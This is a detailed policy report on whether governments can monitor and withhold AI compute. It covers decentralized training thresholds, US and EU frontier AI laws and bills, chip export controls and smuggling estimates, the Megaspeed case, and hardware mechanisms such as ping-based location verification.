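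A fixed compute threshold is easier for decentralized training runs to reach than the frontier, which keeps advancing. If these runs grew 20-fold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Their growth may well slow before then. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing network on record, used people's computers to study proteins, and at its peak it could have done only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But people have invested about $30 billion in the machines that run Bitcoin, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support runs of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

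Splitting the work across many sites is also less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight wasted about a third of the compute, and it roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute for the same performance, so a developer with a choice would rather use a large data center.

Projects like Covenant-72B aren't hard to detect, since they recruit in public and release their models. Kryś and colleagues worry more about stopping them, because when a run has no central operator, a government has nobody it can order to switch it off. A developer that wants to stay hidden can split a run across separate sites, but this mainly weakens the evidence from buildings and electricity. Seven sites of 5,000 chips, a size Scher and Thiergart give as an example, would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. The developer would still have to get more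 than 32,000 chips. As Kryś and colleagues put it, low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need.

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls his argument the strongest skeptical position in the literature. He regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control over computers everywhere. He is right that a rule meant to catch every capable model would require this, but a rule that covers only training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP can ignore nearly all computers. Lowering that threshold would bring the rule closer to the total control he describes.

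### Limits on unmonitored clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends responding to distributed training with chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on the compute and memory of unregistered clusters. Limiting memory is useful because methods like DiLoCo need a full copy of the model at each site. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters and the running averages that guide each adjustment. At that rate, the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered could hold about 80 billion parameters, while a trillion-parameter model would need about 200 H100s at every site. A memory limit could therefore keep small unregistered sites from training very large models in this way, even if thousands of them cooperated.

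This protection is incomplete. Cruz's run divided one copy of the model among 16 stages, so no participant had to store all of it. Small models also keep improving, and an 80-billion-parameter model may eventually be dangerous. Barnett's fallback is to require smaller clusters to register, but he accepts that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

Forensic accounting avoids some of these problems because chips cost money wherever they are. Even renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Investigators can follow payments to chip sellers, cloud companies and landlords without knowing how many buildings the developer used. They need access to the accounts, though, which a government can usually demand from companies at home but not from a foreign state.

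## Whether governments can withhold compute from a developer that refuses safety rules

A regulator that has identified a frontier developer still needs legal power over someone who can stop that developer. A law can use compute for this in three ways. It can impose duties on every developer that crosses a compute threshold, in which case compute only determines who has to comply. It can impose duties on compute suppliers, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Or it can let officials deny chips to a particular developer. The licensing scheme that Belfield and others propose depends on this last power, which governments have so far used mainly against foreign buyers.

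| Measure | What it does with compute | Legal design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP and on very large clusters | Developer and provider duties | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud customer rule (2024) | Identity checks on foreign customers, with power to close accounts | Provider duty; power to withhold from foreigners | Proposal |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties above 10^26 FLOP; customer checks at large clusters | Developer and provider duties | Vetoed |
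| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Chip exports on security conditions | Power to withhold exports | Rescinded May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developer duty | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Transparency duties for frontier developers | Developer duty | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Duties above 10^26 FLOP; emergency orders that also bind a developer's helpers | Developer duty; limited power to withhold | Bill |
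| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of advanced models | Developer duty | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on "inputs" to development | Developer duty | Discussion draft |

### Four measures that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report "the existence and location of these clusters" and their total computing power. The order didn't require developers to pass any test, and no developer could lose chips for failing one.

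A data center could also be too small to require reporting but large enough to host a training run that did. The thresholds were 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 FLOP for training runs. Reaching the cluster threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, but 32,000 H100s can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His party had promised this in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order "hinders AI innovation". Congress had no say, because Biden had relied on an existing power to collect information from industry, which a new president can stop using at will.

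The know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have banned or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The rule would not have imposed any check on an American company training the same model. Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office, and the part about AI training came from the order that Trump then revoked. The identity checks came from an earlier order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, so a future administration could revive them more easily.

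SB 1047 would have extended customer checks to American developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes know-your-customer duties for cluster operators, including the ability to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that the shutdown duty also covered running models, and that the state could seek civil penalties from operators that failed to comply. A court, however, would probably have decided whether to shut down an unwilling customer. SB 1047 defined a cluster by the same 10^20 operations per second, so a company renting out 32,000 H100s could have skipped the checks. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill that lapsed in January 2025, used the same figure to define a "covered data center".

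Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. His objection, much like Hooker's, was to the threshold, and he made no separate case against the cloud duties in his veto message. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later bills in California, New York and Michigan shifted from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the controversy. California's next frontier law kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the cloud duties and their checks on private clusters.

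The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025, made access to chips depend on how their owner behaved. It let close allies buy freely, barred sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and set quotas for most of the world of about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips per country through 2027. Data-center operators could exceed the quotas if they met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and reported on their chips.

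These conditions protected chips and models from theft. They didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, although Commerce could have used the same structure to require such tests. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. A license open to any developer that does the required tests would avoid the last complaint because it wouldn't rank countries, but it wouldn't avoid the complaint about burdens.

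### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops the model or puts it on the market, so the Act's provider duties don't fall on cloud companies.

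Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can't order a cloud company to stop serving a developer that ignores its orders, and it has little power over a company that trains in Virginia and sells nothing in Europe.

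California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The heavier duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies that also exceed a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, but they choose most of the content.

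This may be as much as legislators can currently agree on. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. It also notes that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models before the politics turned against regulation.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has gone back to considering stronger powers, but the main bills are mostly about models, not chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it and notify the government of serious incidents. The other duties depend on size:

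| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main additional duties | Safety framework, annual audit, registration | Assessment at least every six months by a government-licensed verifier |

Obernolte and Trahan's bill lets a Commerce official raise its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP by regulation, but not lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model with a dangerous capability using less compute than that, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Until then, the government couldn't use the bill's emergency powers on the model, because those also apply only above the threshold.

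A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a statement of its ownership and paying a fee. This registration duty resembles a license, but the filing contains no safety test for an official to judge, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The official must also publish a list of companies that have filed. The bill's sections on reporting, registration and verification put duties on developers and verifiers, not on data centers or chip sellers. Congress could fairly simply turn registration into a provider duty by forbidding cloud companies to rent large clusters to frontier developers that should be on the list but aren't.

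Its emergency section might reach cloud companies indirectly. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would bind the developer and anyone who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. If a developer ignored the order and kept training on rented chips, a cloud company that knew about the order and kept those chips running could plausibly be acting in concert with the developer. Federal courts already use similar wording to enforce injunctions against people who help someone defy them.

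This would let the government withhold compute, but only in extreme cases. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that refuses an audit may not pose such a risk, and if it does, the government might not be able to prove it without the audit.

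Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with two December proposals and find it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July text would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

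Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But the license is for releasing the model, so a developer could have trained it and copied it to any number of servers before officials decided.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies comply with limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an input on any ordinary reading, and the easiest one to limit with a number, so a regulator could argue that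 this clause permits capping the FLOP used in a developer's next training run.

A developer facing such a cap would probably challenge it in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a limit on the industry's largest investments could well be one. Adding "including computing power" after "inputs" would remove most of the doubt. Even then, the duty would fall on the developer, not its cloud provider. If a developer with a cap of 10^27 FLOP ordered enough chips for five times that, the provider could deliver them without violating this clause. The government evaluators in the company might notice, but they would have to act against the developer.

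*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would apply almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will be about 11 times bigger by then (5^1.5 ≈ 11). Hashim and colleagues' comparison of three proposals mentions no duty on data centers or chip sellers in any of them.

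Some other bills address how to stop a model that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. SB 1047 would have given the cloud company a switch as well, which matters if the developer refuses to use its own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

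One bill in a package from Senator Mark Warner would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the package as imposing mandatory federal oversight on the models and the data centers that support them. Such oversight could let the government monitor data centers, but it is not the same as requiring them to turn away a customer.

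### Whether existing US law would be enough

No US statute clearly allows the government to deny chips to an American developer because it skipped safety tests. Export law is the strongest existing tool, but it covers chips that leave the country or go to foreigners. The Chip Security Act also focuses on where exported chips end up. As a result, the Commerce Department could more easily make chip purchases depend on safety tests for a French startup than for a Californian one.

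Emergency economic powers have a similar limit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the cloud customer proposal relied, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A president could try to meet that requirement by arguing that foreign spies might steal an American developer's model, but the law is designed to block dealings that involve foreigners, and a purely domestic cloud contract usually doesn't involve any.

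The Defense Production Act is a better candidate. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary to promote the national defense, and cloud computing is arguably a service or a facility. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without serious disruption. Those conditions fit a shortage of chips for the military much better than a dispute over a developer's safety testing. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

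Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so the US government could also try to withhold them through import law. After an investigation by the Commerce Department, the president can restrict imports that threaten national security. These restrictions normally apply to a type of product or a country of origin. Using them to refuse chips to one American company while its rivals kept buying would be new and would end up in court.

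Even without these laws, cloud companies can refuse a customer if their contracts allow it. But one company's refusal achieves little if the developer can rent from a competitor, and if several companies agreed to refuse the developer, they would risk an antitrust suit for organizing a boycott. A statute requiring refusal would largely solve both problems, since it would bind every provider at once and give each a legal reason to break its contract.

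### Which companies would have to refuse

The developers with the most compute have very different relationships with the companies that supply it.

| Developer | Main supplier of its compute | Obstacle to a fair refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Supplier and developer are the same company |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Supplier and developer are the same company |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Supplier and developer are the same company |
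| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft is a major shareholder; several suppliers have very large contracts |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | Amazon and Google are investors; Google and SpaceX are also competitors |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outside cloud companies could therefore cut off about half of the compute these developers use. Most of the rest belongs to the companies that train on it. Requiring Google's data-center division to refuse Google DeepMind would amount to ordering Google to stop training, which a regulator could do directly without relying on control over compute.

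Someone outside the company would still have to check that it had obeyed. Chip suppliers could apply the slower pressure Belfield proposes. Nvidia could stop selling to Meta, and TSMC could stop making Google's chips.

Outside cloud companies also have reasons to keep supplying a developer that refuses safety rules. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI. The penalty for supplying a banned customer would have to be large enough to outweigh those losses. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.15% of that contract. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has a similar conflict of interest because it has agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

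A provider could also be too eager to refuse customers. Google and SpaceX sell compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and a vague duty to turn away unsafe customers would give them an excuse to hurt a rival. If providers only have to check for a valid license, a provider that has invested in the developer must reach the same decision as one that competes with it.

Cutting off a very large developer would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If regulators closed all of OpenAI's cloud accounts over a missing audit, ChatGPT's users would lose access, and so would the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Regulators would be reluctant to do this, and OpenAI would know it, which makes the threat less credible.

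Denying a developer additional chips is a more believable punishment. It leaves existing services running but gradually holds the developer back. If its rivals' training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use about 2.2 times as much compute after six months. The developer could respond by moving chips from serving users to research. If it had split its compute evenly between the two, moving all of it to research would double its research compute, enough to match about five months of that growth, but it would lose its paying customers.

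### Whether fines or release bans could replace it

The FRONTIER Act's July text caps fines at $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke three duties for 90 days could owe $270 million, much less than the $1 billion that a three-month lead was worth in the earlier example. The EU caps fines at 3% of annual revenue, which would be $1 billion for a company with revenue of about $33 billion. For Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, the cap would be about $10.5 billion.

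The July text also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. This probably matters more than the fine, because a company that disobeys a court can face rising penalties and its executives can go to jail. For five to ten well-known companies with offices, employees and bank accounts in the United States, court orders might work about as well as threats to their compute, with the advantage of also working on Google and Meta.

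A release ban addresses the competitive problem even more directly, because a developer that skips its tests can't sell the model and so can't take customers from careful rivals. Officials also don't have to tell training from inference or decide which chips to switch off. If the rule's only purpose were to spread the alignment tax fairly, a release ban with large fines would probably be enough for companies that want to sell in the countries enforcing it.

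A ban does less to prevent theft and dangerous internal use, the risks before release that Sastry and colleagues describe. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would narrow this gap by covering internal use, but only at companies the government already knows about. A ban is also nearly useless against a developer that defies it by publishing its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

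Withholding compute is most useful against developers that courts would struggle to punish. A shell company could spend all its money renting chips for one large training run and have none left to pay a fine. Its cloud provider would still have assets, so serious penalties for failing to identify customers would give the provider a reason to find out who was behind the order before providing the chips.

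## Whether controlled chips stay under control

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Its export controls are the main real-world test of whether a government can deny compute to developers who want it. The controls serve national security and don't require any safety practice, but enforcing a safety license would also require keeping chips away from buyers who don't qualify.

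### Export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment that makes them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries have also needed a license for these chips anywhere outside the United States. Commerce reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

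Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when Commerce began to require licenses for them. Commerce lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have bought. CNAS (2026),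 a Washington think tank, estimates that this limit would allow up to 850,000 H200s. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by then, according to IFP, another think tank.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Those 600,000 chips could support 18 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to China.

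How well licensing works also depends on how well officials check applicants. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. A safety regulator with too few staff could make the same mistake.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

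Smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to "one estimate" cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is consistent with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, which has a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but a count of 378,000 chips.

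Epoch AI puts the computing power of the 466,000 chips at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many were faster Blackwell chips. That is enough to sustain about 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, and it would be around a third of all the AI compute in China.

Nobody has counted these chips. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and combines them, giving more weight to the first:

| | Starting point | Main uncertainty | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
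|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents | How much smuggling anyone detects | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of vendors in China, multiplied by sales per vendor | How much a typical vendor sells | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | | | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The diversion estimate rests largely on two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Epoch AI also has to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its median guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range is 10% to 80%. The resale estimate has a similar weakness, since the assumed sales per vendor range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

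Other evidence makes it unlikely that the true number is close to zero. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and trade and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, though the developers could have rented those chips in another country.

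CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute. A regulator trying to rule out a single undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP could lose track of only 0.16%, so the export controls leak roughly 20 times too much for that purpose. But most known resellers deal in small quantities. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would take 26 years to complete such a run. Large diversions matter much more. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company.

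Grunewald points out that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Asking this little-known customer where it planned to run the servers might have stopped the sale.

Fewer chips might escape control under a domestic safety license than under the export ban. Smuggled chips end up in a country whose government doesn't enforce the American ban, and reselling them there is legal. An unlicensed developer in California would have to hide its chips from the police, its landlord and its electricity company for as long as it used them.

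### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed chips in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

Megaspeed's history should have prompted questions. In November 2023 it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, four days after a newly created Singaporean entity became its owner and three weeks after the Commerce Department blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Megaspeed had no customers or experience at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then promised to be its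 main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and suppliers shipped chips without a license because the company was Singaporean on paper.

US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it didn't say how many were in each place. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The evidence for smuggling is therefore much weaker than the evidence for renting. The 50,000 chips make up about 40% of the allegations in Epoch AI's diversion estimate, which allows that none of these chips may have reached China.

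Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One cloud company's refusal to serve an unlicensed developer could fail in the same way if other companies still served it. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. He gave no total for the chips that went to Megaspeed. The central register that Belfield and others propose would have recorded each sale to Megaspeed, including those by other companies, but would not have shown that Alibaba was using the chips.

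### The November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips on November 16, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center, "wherever located", if the sender knows the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign company needs this US license even to transfer chips that are already abroad to another foreign company.

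The rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting many of them to Alibaba, it then needs a license. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network, are exempt.

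"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

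A Chinese developer could try to rent just under 750 H100s in each of 43 data centers. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, including over digital links. This clearly covers one company's connected sites. It is less clear whether it covers sites that unrelated companies own and only the customer connects, which is how some distributed training methods work.

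A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Commerce can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports certain details. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have chips made through companies in other countries, and it formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had never enforced.

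The rule's stated purpose is to stop foreign companies from using American chips to train or run models that could support weapons development, espionage or disinformation. Its requirements don't depend on how carefully a developer tests its models, so an American company that does no testing can still receive chips in Malaysia without a license.

The rule's legal design, though, is close to what a compute-based safety license needs. It makes suppliers investigate who owns their customers, covers rented as well as purchased chips, and keeps applying after the sale. Commerce could in principle grant licenses to foreign data centers only if they turned away developers without safety approval. It would need a different law to impose the same condition on data centers in the United States. The export rules don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, and the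 Council on Foreign Relations says this loophole may have helped Megaspeed get chips through a Chinese server maker's American affiliate.

### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip has left the country, the government has no reliable way of knowing where it goes, as a researcher told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A chip typically passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and the bureau has few people to follow it. Location verification would let the chip itself provide evidence. The most promising version, often called a ping check, measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and return:

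1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms that the right chip answered, and notes the time the exchange took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

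$$\text{maximum distance} = 200\ \text{km/ms} \times \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

5. Other servers repeat the test. The chip has to be inside all of the resulting circles.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It can't be in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Slow equipment or an indirect cable can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The same result is much less useful near a border. A 1,000-kilometer circle around Hanoi includes a large part of southern China, so the regulator would need a closer server and a faster reply.

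IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that location verification is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help with export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that running it would take several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 40 H100s. The same paper rates software versions as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Versions with strong tamper protection still need research and development.

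CSET's researchers compared ping checks with physical inspections, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways to locate a chip electronically. They judged only physical inspections and ping checks to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. The researchers recommend physical inspections mainly as a supplement, for example to follow up on an odd ping result.

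The benefits are harder to quantify. According to Tavenner, the researchers expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter. A chip that doesn't respond to a check may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its box, so the regulator has to be willing to send someone to look.

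A regulator enforcing a safety license needs to know more than where the chips are. Chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from a Malaysian data center would have passed every location check. Location checks would be most useful for keeping a chip register accurate, because a developer couldn't secretly move 32,000 chips from a declared building in Singapore to an undeclared one in another region.

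### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 negotiators were considering the act as part of the annual defense bill, with final text due in December. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Commerce could choose ping checks, audits at the buyer's site or another method. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they couldn't confirm.

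Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. She also thinks the deadlines are much too long. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law this month, those mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The bill would allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not require it to. A safety regulator would want that record more than any other part of the bill. The bill also would not cover chips that stay in the United States or provide a way to switch chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing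 would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) Nvidia has campaigned against such features.

### Licenses and checks inside the chip

A chip that needed permission to keep running would give regulators leverage over developers that own their data centers, such as Google and Meta. The regulator would issue a signed digital permit for a set amount of computation or a set period. The chip would check the signature, count down its allowance, and stop or slow down if the regulator didn't renew the permit. In one proposal, the chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance. A regulator could refuse renewal to a developer that had skipped its tests.

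Workload checks, based on confidential computing, would let a regulator confirm that a developer had run a certain safety test and verify the result.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms from published research. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Mechanism | What it would do | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm which chips are in a building | Deployable now |
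| Chip registry | Track each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Remote attestation | Let a chip prove its identity and the state of its software | Near-term with existing commercial features; needs research to withstand a hostile government |
| Workload checks | Prove facts about a job without revealing its contents | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Let inspectors confirm how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
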